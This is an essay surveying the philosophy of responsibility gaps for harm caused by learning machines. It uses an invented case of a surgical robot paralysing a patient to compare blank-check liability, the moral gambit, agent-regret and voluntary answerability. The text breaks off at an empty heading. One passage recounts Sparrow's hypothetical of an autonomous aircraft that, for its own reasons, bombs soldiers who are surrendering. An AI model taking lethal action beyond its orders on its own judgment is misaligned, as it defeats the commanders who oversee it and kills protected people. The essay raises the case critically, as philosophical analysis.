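# Taking Responsibility Voluntarily for Harm Caused by Autonomous AI

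## The responsibility gap and the person who caused harm without fault

When a machine injures someone, people ordinarily look for a person to hold responsible, usually whoever was using the machine or whoever built it. That person is harder to identify when the machine learns and acts without moment-to-moment instructions, and since the early 2000s a number of philosophers have argued that sometimes there will be no such person. They call this a responsibility gap, in which it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. One proposed remedy is for someone to take responsibility voluntarily, assuming a responsibility that they would not otherwise have, or would not clearly have. Philosophers who like the idea disagree about most of the details, including whether the volunteer takes on blame and punishment or something milder, and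 whether the offer has to come before the harm.

An invented case helps to distinguish the proposals. A hospital buys a surgical robot that operates on spines autonomously and keeps adjusting its technique with experience. The developer has tested it well. A surgeon chooses a suitable patient, explains the risks, sets up the robot according to procedure and watches it work. Partway through, the robot makes an unexpected cut too quickly for anyone to stop it, and the patient wakes up paralysed. The inquiry finds no defect and no carelessness. The surgeon, the developer who led the design or the hospital executive who decided to use the robot might voluntarily take responsibility. None of them is at fault, if fault means doing something harmful or wrong, or omitting something required, without justification or excuse. The patient may well still feel that someone ought to be responsible.

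### Who could be to blame?

The term "responsibility gap" dates from 2004, when Matthias applied it to learning machines in *The responsibility gap*. The paper argues that it is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had control because it specifies what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as directed accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

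Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and uses them to pick its route. When the vehicle falls into a hole, no operator has steered it there, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. A program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images is closer to the surgical robot. Its designers made it err towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse, so some healthy people will get a frightening diagnosis. The program is meant for places that have no expert to check its results.

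The technical part of Matthias's argument concerns what a programmer can know. Someone who writes a program line by line can read it back and find the mistake. In a neural network, the learned information is spread across many numerical weights, and Matthias held that its makers could infer that information only by running tests. If a system uses reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error, and keeps learning while in use, errors are part of how it works, and its makers have to permit them if they want it to improve.

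Matthias allows that some responsibility remains, since a manufacturer might have to answer for selling a learning elevator without properly warning of its dangers. An earlier version of his Mars example is awkward for his argument. A technician on Earth steers the vehicle through a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible for that either, and that society absorbs the cost. Harm without a responsible person is therefore not new, but learning machines add a growing class of such cases, in tasks that people are unwilling to give up. Whether an increase in number is enough to turn accidents into a moral problem is open to question, and a lost rover is a weak test of it.

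In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and shown that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion about orders. The AI had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, so who should face one when an AI does it?

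If an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target, its programmers should be held responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that this could happen, in which case the buyers accepted the risk. A system that learns from its surroundings will also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The case for holding the commanding officer responsible seems stronger, because an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, but it weakens the more the weapon, unlike a shell, really chooses its own target. The officer would then be punished for a decision they did not control.

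The only remaining candidate for blame is the machine. An army could dismantle it or lock it up, but on Sparrow's view punishment has to make its object suffer, and it is hard to imagine that the machine would. Punishing it would also give a grieving relative little comfort. Sparrow thinks such weapons will be in the same uneasy position as child soldiers, who have enough independence that their commanders do not control them but too little understanding to be responsible themselves. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, reduce the dilemma to a choice between irrationally blaming a machine that feels nothing and unfairly blaming a person who had no part in the act. They propose a "blank check", by which someone of high standing accepts the blame in advance.

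Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and killing people on any other terms treats them like vermin. Sparrow's requirement is that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". The first half seems to allow for volunteers, although Sparrow does not discuss this possibility. Sparrow also says that the relatives of the dead are entitled to learn why those people died. A person could perhaps meet some of that demand without being a fit target for punishment.

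The surgical robot is a less extreme machine than Sparrow's weapon. The case requires only that the people around the robot could neither foresee nor prevent the cut, not that the robot has goals of its own, so it is closer to the cases Matthias describes. This also makes it easier to say that there is no responsibility gap, only bad luck of a kind that surgery has always involved.

Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their 2025 survey, *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon describe two ways of resisting the problem. One is to show that somebody meets the usual conditions for responsibility after all. The other is to class the cases as accidents and treat the urge to find a culprit as a mistake. Other writers accept the problem and want to loosen the conditions. Oimann and Tollon trace much of the dispute to an older one about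 whether people's practice of holding one another responsible determines who is responsible or only reflects it.

A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), argues that somebody usually does meet the conditions for responsibility. Suppose a driver who knows they have epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment but is still responsible, having knowingly taken the risk. By the same reasoning, the surgeon, who knew that spinal operations can paralyse people, would be responsible for this patient's paralysis. The comparison seems unfair to the surgeon, who had good reason to operate, whereas someone who drives despite a known risk of seizures has arguably already done something wrong. The chapter also concedes that a responsibility gap may remain where no one could have foreseen the consequences.

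### What "responsible" can mean

Even where there is supposed to be a responsibility gap, people are still causally responsible for the harm. The surgeon started the robot, the developer designed it and the executive brought it into the building, so all three helped cause the patient's paralysis. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates how little this implies with the example of a laboratory scientist who gets a fly in the eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison, killing several colleagues. Most people would want to punish the scientist for dropping the tube on purpose, but few would want to punish someone for causing the deaths by accident.

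Only the second scientist is liable, in the sense of being open to blame or punishment. Sparrow looked for this kind of liability and could not find it. Liability to pay is separate, because the hospital's insurer can pay the patient a large sum without anyone having to think badly of the surgeon.

Answerability, as the philosopher Maximilian Kiener defined it in 2022, is an obligation to explain oneself and respond to the people harmed. It requires more than paying compensation, but it does not imply that one deserves blame. Matthias came close to this distinction at the start of his argument, noting that calling a person responsible can mean either that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that they are a proper target for attitudes such as resentment. He makes little use of the difference after that. It matters here because the surgeon might be able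 to give the patient a full and honest account of the operation even though the surgeon did nothing wrong.

The last kind is forward-looking responsibility, an obligation to make sure that something happens. Someone has to arrange the patient's rehabilitation, and someone has to decide whether the robot should operate again. These duties can fall to people who played no part in the injury.

Forward-looking responsibility has little to do with taking responsibility prospectively, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone takes responsibility prospectively when they do so before any harm has occurred. If the executive announces on the day the robot arrives that they will answer for any injury it causes, they take responsibility prospectively, but the responsibility is backward-looking because they will have to account for an injury after it has happened. If the surgeon promises after the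 operation to see the patient through rehabilitation, they take forward-looking responsibility retrospectively.

### The lorry driver

The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a case similar to the surgeon's, in which a lorry driver runs over and kills a child. The driver is sober and attentive, is keeping to a safe speed and has maintained the lorry, so is not at fault. Williams thought the driver would still feel something that no onlooker could, not even a passenger in the same cab. He called this feeling agent-regret.

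Ordinary regret is the thought that things would have been much better if they had gone differently, and anyone who hears of the accident can have it. Agent-regret is a person's regret about their own action, including unintended harm they caused by doing something intentionally. The driver meant to drive down the road, and by doing so killed a child. Agent-regret includes a wish to have acted differently, and it typically shows in a desire to make amends. Williams proposed testing for it by asking whether the driver's unease would end on hearing that an insurance company had paid the family. If it would, the driver was only worried about who should bear the cost. A driver who feels agent-regret wants to do something in person.

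Agent-regret differs from guilt because guilt involves the thought that one has done wrong. The lorry driver can feel agent-regret while knowing that they did nothing wrong, and Williams denied that this makes the feeling confused. Friends will rightly tell the driver that it was not their fault, but they would be uneasy about a driver who needed no reassurance and saw the accident as a bystander would within minutes.

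The surgeon fits this description fairly well, although the patient, unlike the child, had agreed to run a risk. It is less clear whether the developer and the executive fit it. The developer's last contribution may have been months before the operation, and the executive's was a decision to buy the robot. Both did something intentional that led to the injury, which is all that Williams's description strictly requires, but the robot then made adjustments of its own, which a lorry does not do. We would expect the developer to feel something, but we would not expect everyone who ever worked on the robot to feel what the surgeon feels.

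Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, treats this feeling as part of a good character. Wolf compares two truck drivers who have both put off having their brakes checked, which raised the risk of an accident by ten percent. One hits and kills a child who runs in front of the truck, and the other gets home safely. They are equally at fault, so in Wolf's view they deserve equal blame. Suppose the driver who killed the child reasons that thousands of people are just as careless every day, and thinks no more about it. The reasoning may be accurate, but it is still appalling, because the driver accepts whatever blame is due and treats the death as having little else to do with them.

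Wolf thinks such a driver lacks a nameless virtue, a willingness to answer for one's actions and their consequences, broadly understood. It leads people to offer to pay for a vase they broke even when it is unclear whether they were careless. The virtue is valuable partly because it resembles generosity. A bystander who offered to pay would be generous too, but people would find that offer slightly puzzling, while they more or less expect it from the person who broke the vase. Wolf takes this to show that people also want one another to accept that accidents are part of who they are. The drivers in the driving example were slightly negligent, but Wolf extends the point to agents who were not at fault. Wolf also suggests that a wider version of the virtue might move the head of an agency to take the blame for harm that its practices caused, a case close to the hospital executive's. Like other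 virtues, this one can be taken too far, and Wolf does not say how much of it is right.

Sussman's *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* sets out the doubts about agent-regret at length before defending it. It seems paradoxical that the driver should feel something like self-blame when other people, with exactly the same beliefs about the accident, should not blame the driver at all. David Enoch avoids the paradox by leaving self-blame out of his account. There are also several reasons a decent driver would act contrite even if the feeling itself made no sense. People are biased in their own favour, so a driver who seems blameless has reason to wait for someone else to confirm it. Withholding an apology one owes is also worse than offering one nobody needed. In the first hours, the parents may need someone to be angry with, and letting them be angry with the driver can be a kindness.

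All three explanations apply almost unchanged to the surgeon, and the first is probably stronger there because it is hard to reconstruct what happened inside a learning system. But once a competent inquiry has cleared the surgeon and the patient's anger has cooled, the explanations give the surgeon no further reason to make amends.

Sussman also asks Wolf why the virtue should concern harms that people cause more than harms they fail to prevent, and whether it calls for pride when an accident turns out well. If a cyclist who cannot stop knocks a child out of the path of a truck, should the child's parents be grateful? Sussman's more serious objection is that Wolf leaves out self-reproach and the urge to make amends that comes with it, leaving only a personal sort of regret that the driver's friends could share. Wolf's driver does want to help the family, so the criticism may be too strong,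 but it identifies the part of agent-regret that most needs a defence.

Sussman's own defence is that the driver was an innocent threat as the lorry bore down on the child, someone whom others could rightly have stopped by force. Bad luck had made the driver and the family enemies. Afterwards they need a way to acknowledge this and return to normal terms, and because no ritual exists for this, they use the ritual of apology. It is unclear whether this defence helps the surgeon, because the threat to the patient came from the robot the surgeon was standing beside.

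Even if Sussman is right that the surgeon ought to feel agent-regret, it does not follow that the surgeon is more than causally responsible for the paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes two careful drivers, one of whom hits a dog that runs into the road. People might expect the two to react differently, yet neither seems to deserve a worse moral assessment. Even if the surgeon's regret is fitting, that does not entitle the patient to demand anything from the surgeon, such as an explanation.

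Wolf's virtue goes beyond feeling, since it moves people to apologise and to pay. But Wolf holds that blameworthiness depends on fault alone, so a faultless surgeon does not become blameworthy by offering to take the blame. A volunteer becomes responsible only if something turns willingness into an obligation that the patient can hold the volunteer to, and the lorry driver's regret, however fitting, does not do that by itself.

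## Accepting blame in advance: the blank check proposal

Champagne and Tonkens base their blank check on a prior agreement. A document that a surgeon signs before an operation might give the patient a claim on the surgeon, while the surgeon's regret afterward does not. Champagne and Tonkens accept Sparrow's reasons for not blaming the programmers or the machine, and disagree only with his conclusion that nobody could be responsible.

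Champagne and Tonkens think the problem arises only if a robot can choose its own ends and disobey its orders but cannot suffer. Engineers could build robots that always obey, or perhaps robots that feel pain, but Champagne and Tonkens think both ideas avoid the problem.

They next separate responsibility from causation. The word "chair" refers to chairs only because speakers treat it that way, and nobody could discover the link by examining a chair. In the same way, they think, people can link a person to a robot's acts by agreement, even if the person did nothing else to bring those acts about. They admit that scapegoating works like this too, but their proposal differs because it requires informed consent. Volunteers in medical research take on some responsibility for the risks by agreeing to them, and a commander who knows that the robots may do terrible things can agree to take the blame.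 If someone forces the commander to sign, the commander is not liable, and the person who forced them arguably is.

The comparison with medical research is weaker than it looks. Someone who joins a drug trial accepts a risk to their own body and gives up some grounds for complaint if they fall ill, but they do not become blameworthy for the illness. Consent can settle who bears a harm, but the proposal needs a further argument to show that it can also settle who deserves blame.

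Champagne and Tonkens propose that commanders accept responsibility in advance in exchange for the prestige of high office. Taking the blame or praise for whatever the robots do would be a "nonnegotiable" condition of being, for example, a president or a general. The punishment might be loss of rank, a fine or prison. They compare this to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for the officers' conduct as part of the job, though critics can fault the comparison because a captain trains and disciplines those officers. A leader who is too uneasy about the robots to accept the blame should not deploy them, and if nobody will accept it, the robots should not be used. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would agree to these terms, and think the answers might be enough to halt development. They claim only that someone can fairly take the blame if an army uses the weapons,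 and they do not endorse the weapons themselves.

### From weapons to all robots

*A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) extends the proposal to every autonomous robot. The signer is now whoever switches the robot on, and no longer needs to hold high office. Champagne and Tonkens call this responsibility "moral answerability", but it includes blame and punishment, so it is liability in the sense used here, not Kiener's milder answerability. Signing does not immediately make anyone blameworthy, since the robot may never do anything bad.

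*Taking Responsibility Voluntarily for Harm Caused by Autonomous AI* compares the blank check with its alternatives by who proposes that a person should be responsible, and whether they do so before or after the harm. This gives four possible positions for the surgeon.

| | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The surgeon offers** | *Blank check:* the surgeon agrees to take the blame for whatever the robot does, then switches it on | *Martyr:* the surgeon asks for the blame once the patient is paralysed |
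| **Others impose it** | *Framing:* the hospital names the surgeon as the person to blame, without asking | *Scapegoat:* the hospital picks the surgeon to blame once the patient is paralysed |

A fifth option, pretense, is to blame the robot as if it cared. Champagne and Tonkens compare this to a case in Falaise, France, in 1386, when the authorities dressed a pig in a man's clothes and hanged it for harming infants. The hanging may have satisfied the crowd, but the pig's owner did not have to answer for the harm. They add that if a society may solve moral problems by pretending, it could eliminate illiteracy by deciding that illiterate people are not people.

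They reject framing and scapegoating as unjust because the person blamed never agreed to it and there is no good reason to choose that person over anyone else. They would also reject offers from martyrs, because someone who volunteers only after the harm has no prior tie to it. Of the options, they consider only the blank check just.

They also claim that accepting blame in advance is a deterrent. A person who will take the blame has a reason, before any harm occurs, to train the robot for longer, test it harder or leave it switched off. Because nobody may activate the robot without signing, there will always be someone to blame, whereas a volunteer may never come forward after a disaster. The signature also identifies one person among the many financiers, engineers and assembly workers involved.

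These are real advantages, but a threat can make people careful even when carrying it out would be unjust. A hospital could probably make its surgeons very careful by threatening to punish their families. Champagne and Tonkens seem to recognise this, since they treat justice as the main test and deterrence as an added benefit. The proposal therefore depends on whether agreeing in advance to take the blame makes it fair to blame someone who did nothing wrong.

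### Blame without fault

Kiener argued in 2022 that people cannot make themselves blameworthy by accepting blame in advance. Suppose the surgeon signs, the robot paralyses the patient and the inquiry finds no carelessness. If the surgeon was not at fault, blame is inappropriate, and the signature cannot change that, just as people cannot make themselves worthy of hatred by announcing that they are. If the surgeon was at fault, blame is appropriate even without the signature.

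Kiener thinks this holds under any of the main theories of blame. Some philosophers hold that blame is a negative moral judgement, others that it is a kind of anger, and others that it is a change in one's relationship with the person blamed. On each view, some fault in the person is needed to distinguish blame from sadness or disappointment. Punishment faces the same difficulty, because a criminal sentence communicates blame.

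Under strict liability, the law sometimes convicts people without proof that they were blameworthy. Kiener considers whether this could justify the blank check, and finds another dilemma. Strict liability offences are mostly minor and carry little stigma, and the burden normally falls on those who profit from a dangerous activity. A commander convicted over a massacre would suffer enormous stigma, and is not the main beneficiary of the weapons. Consent might make this fairer, but only if the commander had real control over what they were accepting. A commander who has to sign to get the job chooses once, with little idea of what the robots will do. If commanders could instead accept or refuse responsibility while in the job, the arrangement would be fairer, but some would refuse and the responsibility gap would reopen.

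This argument about strict liability seems less damaging than the one about fault. Under Champagne and Tonkens's rule, a robot is not used unless someone signs for it, so if a commander refuses, the robot stays in storage and does no harm that nobody can be blamed for. The leader who signs also decides whether to deploy the robots, which is more control than Kiener allows for. But control over that decision, however much, does not make it fitting to blame someone who is not at fault.

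Champagne and Tonkens reply that the signer is not completely faultless, because the harm would not have happened if the signer had not vouched for the robot and switched it on. They call this indirect fault and say it is enough when the person has consented and no other fault is available. They also point out that the person who activates an autonomous robot knows that it could cause harm, even though they cannot know that it will. They say we should not blame people for dangers that nobody could have thought of, but once someone knows that there is an unknown danger, we can start to talk about negligence and undue risk.

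This does not seem to avoid Kiener's objection. Making a harm possible is not a fault, and the patient's consent was just as necessary for the operation as the surgeon's switching on the robot. So the reply has to rest mainly on the surgeon's knowledge of the risk. But the surgeon, unlike the driver with epilepsy, had good reason to take a known risk. If the robot was so unpredictable that no careful surgeon would have used it, the surgeon was at fault for using it, with or without a signature. The document would only help to prove what the surgeon knew.

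Champagne, one of the two philosophers, has since made the reply harder to defend. In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), Champagne argues that words such as "reckless" and "negligent" are misplaced if nothing links a robot's misbehaviour to what its manufacturer did or intended. This reasoning also seems to apply to a surgeon whose robot made the cut by itself. Champagne still holds that people must accept the consequences before they release a robot. But if they were not reckless, the case for blaming them rests on their consent, which Kiener had already said was not enough.

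A remark that Champagne and Tonkens make in passing may suggest a better reply. They say that someone who vouches for a robot promises a happy outcome rather than merely hoping for one. Breaking a promise is usually wrong, so the promise could create a fault that would not otherwise have existed, and the signature would no longer be redundant. But the surgeon had no way to ensure that the promise was kept. We normally excuse people who break a promise for that reason, or criticise them for having made it. We still expect them to make up for the loss. For example, a shop that guarantees a washing machine has to replace it when it breaks down, but nobody thinks worse of the shop.

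### Who would have to sign at the hospital?

The original proposal would probably have the hospital executive sign, because the executive holds high office and has the power to decide whether to use the robot. Under the 2023 version, the surgeon would sign, because the surgeon switches the robot on. This change matters because the person with the least say over buying the robot could end up taking the blame for the harm it causes.

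It also makes the signature less voluntary. A politician who dislikes the terms of the presidency can decline to run. A surgeon whose hospital requires signing can look for another hospital, but if they all require it, refusing means giving up a career that took years of training. Champagne and Tonkens say that attaching clearly defined responsibilities to a job is not framing, since whoever takes the job accepts them. That seems right for duties like keeping records, but agreeing to go to prison for an accident surely requires more freedom. Their rule about forced signatures gives the surgeon some protection, and an executive who threatened to fire reluctant surgeons might be liable instead, but they do not say how much pressure counts as force.

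The blank check may not even cover this injury. Champagne and Tonkens designed it for acts such as killing soldiers who are trying to surrender, which would be crimes if a human committed them. A human surgeon who took all reasonable care and still made the same cut would not normally face punishment. So if the blank check does apply, the surgeon is worse off for having used the robot than if they had made the cut themselves. Champagne and Tonkens might answer that a machine that only adjusts its technique to reach a goal people set for it is not autonomous in their sense, and that existing law can deal with it. That would be reasonable, but it would leave the proposal with little to offer in the cases hospitals are likely to face.

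### The moral gambit

In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a similar proposal, which they call a moral gambit, for autonomous weapons. The people who design, develop or use such a weapon know that it may do things they cannot predict. They go ahead hoping that nothing bad will happen, and accept moral responsibility if something does.

Taddeo and Blanchard object to Champagne and Tonkens's proposal to attach this responsibility to an office, because it would then be responsibility in name only. For Taddeo and Blanchard, nobody may impose the gambit or make it part of a job. People must accept it as individuals and accept any blame as a judgement on their own character. Armies should help them decide by choosing interpretable systems, sharing what they know about the risks, auditing the weapons and setting up a process for putting mistakes right.

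Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, since with lethal ones it would be a bet on other people's lives. An unpredictable weapon might attack civilians, whom the laws of war protect. Enemy soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but Taddeo and Blanchard think they did so on the understanding that any killing would be deliberate and within the rules, not the result of a lost bet.

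This restriction still allows some weapons that could kill, because they classify weapons by purpose. A weapon meant only to disable vehicles counts as non-lethal even though it might kill a driver. They ask armies to reduce that risk as far as possible, but whoever accepts the gambit still accepts some risk of the driver's death. Their reason for refusing lethal weapons would not obviously rule out the surgical robot, because the patient, unlike enemy soldiers, heard the risks and agreed to the operation. But Kiener's point about fault applies here too, since a surgeon who sincerely accepts blame as a judgement on their character may be wrong about what their character is.

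In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) focuses less on the theory than on how armies would apply it. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. In the American system, commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, and they have little reason to pursue cases that might reflect badly on them. If nobody faced consequences for Kabul, an officer who had accepted the gambit probably would not face them for damage done by a non-lethal robot. Chomanski suspects that the blank check has similar problems.

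If armies did enforce the gambit, however, officers might refuse to use autonomous weapons even when the weapons would save lives, since people seldom blame an official for harm that a new technology could have prevented. Chomanski gives the example of the American drug regulator's review of the first genetically engineered insulin. The reviewers were ready to approve it after four months, at a time when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. Their supervisor agreed that it was safe and effective but would not sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

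This is a problem for the deterrence argument, according to which every robot left switched off is a success for caution. A surgeon who risks prison whenever the robot makes a bad cut has a strong reason to operate by hand, even if the robot would paralyse fewer patients. Champagne and Tonkens reply that less autonomous robots could provide most or all of the benefits. They may be right about some tasks, but they would be wrong about a surgical robot that is safer because it learns.

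### What armies and governments ask for

In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that responsibility stays with the humans who decide when and how to use force, but that a commander who avoids AI is not automatically innocent. If a well-constrained AI system would probably have spared civilians, a commander who chooses a slower and less discriminating human process is accepting avoidable harm in order to feel morally safe.

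Governments mostly talk about keeping humans responsible and in control, which is different from asking people to volunteer to take the blame. In September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. NATO's principles require clear human responsibility. The expert group met again in Geneva in March 2026 to work on recommendations for a review conference that November, and the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes delegations as still sharply divided. In the United States, a new bill on autonomous weapons would add procedures to existing Pentagon policy, and an article in Small Wars Journal (2026) urged Congress to define the responsibility of human commanders across the whole chain of decisions.

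There is broad agreement that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use force. But *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, observes that recent conflicts suggest such principles are easier to affirm than to implement. There is also a philosophical difficulty, because a rule that some human is always responsible does not explain why it would be fair to blame that human when everybody followed the rules and the weapon still killed the wrong people. The blank check proposal was an attempt to explain why such blame would be fair.

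### Paying for a self-driving car's crash

Companies sometimes volunteer to pay for harm. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. This resembles a blank check, since Volvo committed itself without knowing what crashes would happen. But a company can insure against the cost or add it to the price of its cars, and an injured pedestrian can use the money whoever it comes from. Paying also doesn't imply fault, just as a payout from the hospital's insurer doesn't.

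In 2018, a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she was crossing a road with her bicycle. Champagne and Tonkens recount that prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel, who had been streaming a television show. Because the prosecutors had evidence of fault, they didn't need anyone to volunteer to take the blame.

The hospital executive could likewise promise, on the day the robot arrives, that the hospital will pay for any injury the robot causes. The paralysed patient could then hold the hospital to that promise without showing that anyone was careless. Champagne and Tonkens reject an approach based on payment because they think it would bypass justice as well as the question of what robots can feel. Yet the promise to pay is the only part of the blank check to which Kiener's argument about fault does not apply.

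## Making oneself answerable before or after the harm

If a hospital promises to pay for harm to a patient, the patient will get money, but nobody will have to explain what happened. David Enoch and Maximilian Kiener both argue that people can choose to take responsibility even after the harm, and Kiener's version involves neither blame nor punishment.

### The parent of a teenage offender

In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012), Enoch imagines a parent whose teenage son commits a crime, hurting someone and damaging property. The parent didn't encourage it, and bad parenting didn't cause it. Still, if the parent answers people's hard questions only by saying that somebody else committed the crime, something seems morally wrong with that reply, even though it is true. We would expect the parent to take responsibility in some sense, perhaps by apologising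 for the boy.

Enoch distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. Sometimes "taking responsibility" only means admitting to a responsibility one already has. In the stronger sense that interests Enoch, a person becomes responsible by an act of will. This would be a normative power, the ability to change rights or obligations simply by communicating the intention to do so, as people do when they promise or consent.

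The power to take responsibility has limits. People are already responsible for their own actions, whether or not they accept it, and nobody today can take responsibility for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, because saying the words would change nothing. Enoch calls the area between these extremes the penumbra of a person's agency. It may include the actions of their young children or their country, and the consequences of their own actions that they could not control. People are not responsible for these things but can become responsible by taking responsibility, and sometimes they have a moral duty to do so.

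This lets Enoch explain the faultless lorry driver's agent-regret without accepting moral luck, the idea that luck can affect how responsible a person is. Enoch agrees with Williams that the driver ought to feel agent-regret, but thinks this shows only that the driver has a duty to take responsibility. The duty does depend on luck, since a driver who gets home safely doesn't have it, but that is not paradoxical, because most duties depend on circumstances. Someone who happens to walk past a drowning child, for example, has a duty to help that people in the next street don't have.

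The robot's cut is plausibly in the surgeon's penumbra, since the surgeon started the operation but could not control it. It is less clear what the patient can do if the surgeon refuses to take responsibility. The patient could criticise the refusal, but on Enoch's account the surgeon would still not be responsible for the injury.

### Why it matters that someone owes an answer

Kiener applied a similar idea to AI in 2022. Besides explaining what they did, people who make themselves answerable may have to apologise, check on the injured person's recovery and take precautions against a repeat. Philosophers such as David Shoemaker think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. Kiener drops this condition, so a surgeon can be answerable for a cut that doesn't reflect their judgement.

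Kiener's main argument borrows from David Owens's theory of promising. Owens thinks people have an "authority interest" in controlling what others are obliged to do. If a colleague promises to lend you a car, you can insist on it or let the colleague off, and Owens thinks having that control is good for you in itself. The colleague also has an interest in being able to give you that control. According to Owens, the power to make promises exists because it serves these interests.

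Kiener argues that injured people have an "answerability interest" of the same kind. The patient wants an explanation, but also wants someone to owe it. If someone does, the paralysis is a matter between people, not just a natural misfortune or an insurance case. The patient can also insist on the explanation or waive it, and so has an active part in what happens next. If there is a responsibility gap, nobody owes the patient an explanation until someone volunteers. Volunteering can be good for the surgeon too, as a way to comfort the patient and act generously.

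Because the volunteer's interests also count, the argument supports a power to make oneself answerable but not to make oneself liable to imprisonment. The argument also applies after the harm, because the patient's interest in an answer is then at least as strong as before.

Kiener offers a second argument for readers who doubt that interests can create powers. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that moral principles are correct if nobody could reasonably reject them as a basis for general agreement, and Gary Watson has used this test to defend the power to promise. Kiener thinks a power to make oneself answerable also passes it. People might reasonably reject a power that exposed volunteers to blame or let complete strangers volunteer, but Kiener's version does neither.

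Neither argument shows why promising isn't enough. The surgeon could promise to tell the patient everything, and the patient could hold the surgeon to that. Kiener's best answer is probably that an apology presupposes responsibility. Someone who isn't responsible for an injury can express regret but cannot really apologise, even after promising to. A sceptic could reply that declaring oneself responsible doesn't help either, just as Kiener says that accepting blame does not make a person blameworthy. But answerability consists of obligations, which people can give themselves. That seems a good reply for explaining and following up, but it is less convincing for apologies.

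### Does the patient need a volunteer?

Kiener argues that the patient's interests, however important, do not create the obligations by themselves, because wanting someone to owe you something does not make them owe it. Volunteering is therefore not redundant. For example, you aren't obliged to paint your neighbour's house, however much they would like you to be.

The patient also has a more ordinary interest in receiving an explanation and help, and perhaps anyone who could easily provide these ought to. Kiener grants this for the sake of argument. But a general duty to help people in need does not usually give one person a claim on another, and it cannot require an apology from someone who isn't responsible. Even where an obligation already exists, taking responsibility can make it stronger and more definite. For example, you may already owe a friend help with moving house because the friend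 once helped you, but promising to come can strengthen that obligation. And if dozens of people could help, a volunteer gives the patient a particular person to ask.

On Kiener's account, people can volunteer only if they were involved in developing or using the system. People who were involved are better placed to explain what happened. An answer from a stranger could seem insulting or distract from the people who ought to come forward. Taking responsibility is most valuable when the volunteer was close to the harm in time and place, which Kiener calls proximity, and made an important contribution to it, which he calls relevance. The surgeon was beside the robot when it made the cut. The developer was further away but may have contributed more by designing how the robot learns. The executive was also far from the operating room and contributed only the decision to use the robot.

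### The objection that volunteers are martyrs

Champagne and Tonkens reject martyrs, who volunteer only after the harm. They give the example of a well-meaning Hollywood celebrity who asks to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur. They argue that a moral community should turn the celebrity away, perhaps with counselling or a medal, because accepting the offer would mean helping someone to harm themselves. They do not think Enoch's parent is a counterexample, because we know who the child's parent is and therefore who should step forward, whereas an autonomous robot has no parents.

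Their practical objections are that nobody may volunteer after a disaster, and that an offer made so late does nothing to prevent the harm.

Kiener's involvement condition excludes the celebrity. The injustice is also much smaller when the volunteer is offering an explanation rather than asking to go to prison. Champagne and Tonkens call the involvement condition "fine, as far as it goes", but say that if someone can trace the robot's act to a particular person, the robot was not truly autonomous and we don't need a special solution. This objection seems to confuse involvement with control. The surgeon chose the patient and set up the robot, and so has something to explain, but did not control the cut. The blank check depends on the same distinction, because the person it singles out switched the robot on but is assumed not to control what the robot does.

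The practical objections are stronger. Kiener admits that people might not volunteer. He thinks volunteering can be a duty if the harm is severe and nobody else can respond meaningfully, and he cites Adam Smith, who wrote that people regard offering no apology or atonement as "the highest brutality". Because people neglect their duties, Kiener suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs, as Champagne and Tonkens do with blame. A hospital could require any surgeon who uses the robot to agree beforehand to meet injured patients and answer their questions. This would be much easier to justify than requiring the surgeon to risk prison, and it might encourage some care, though a difficult conversation is a weaker deterrent than a prison sentence. Kiener does not claim that this would close the gap completely. Nobody would be liable to blame or punishment, so people who want a culprit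 would still not have one.

### When people are answerable anyway

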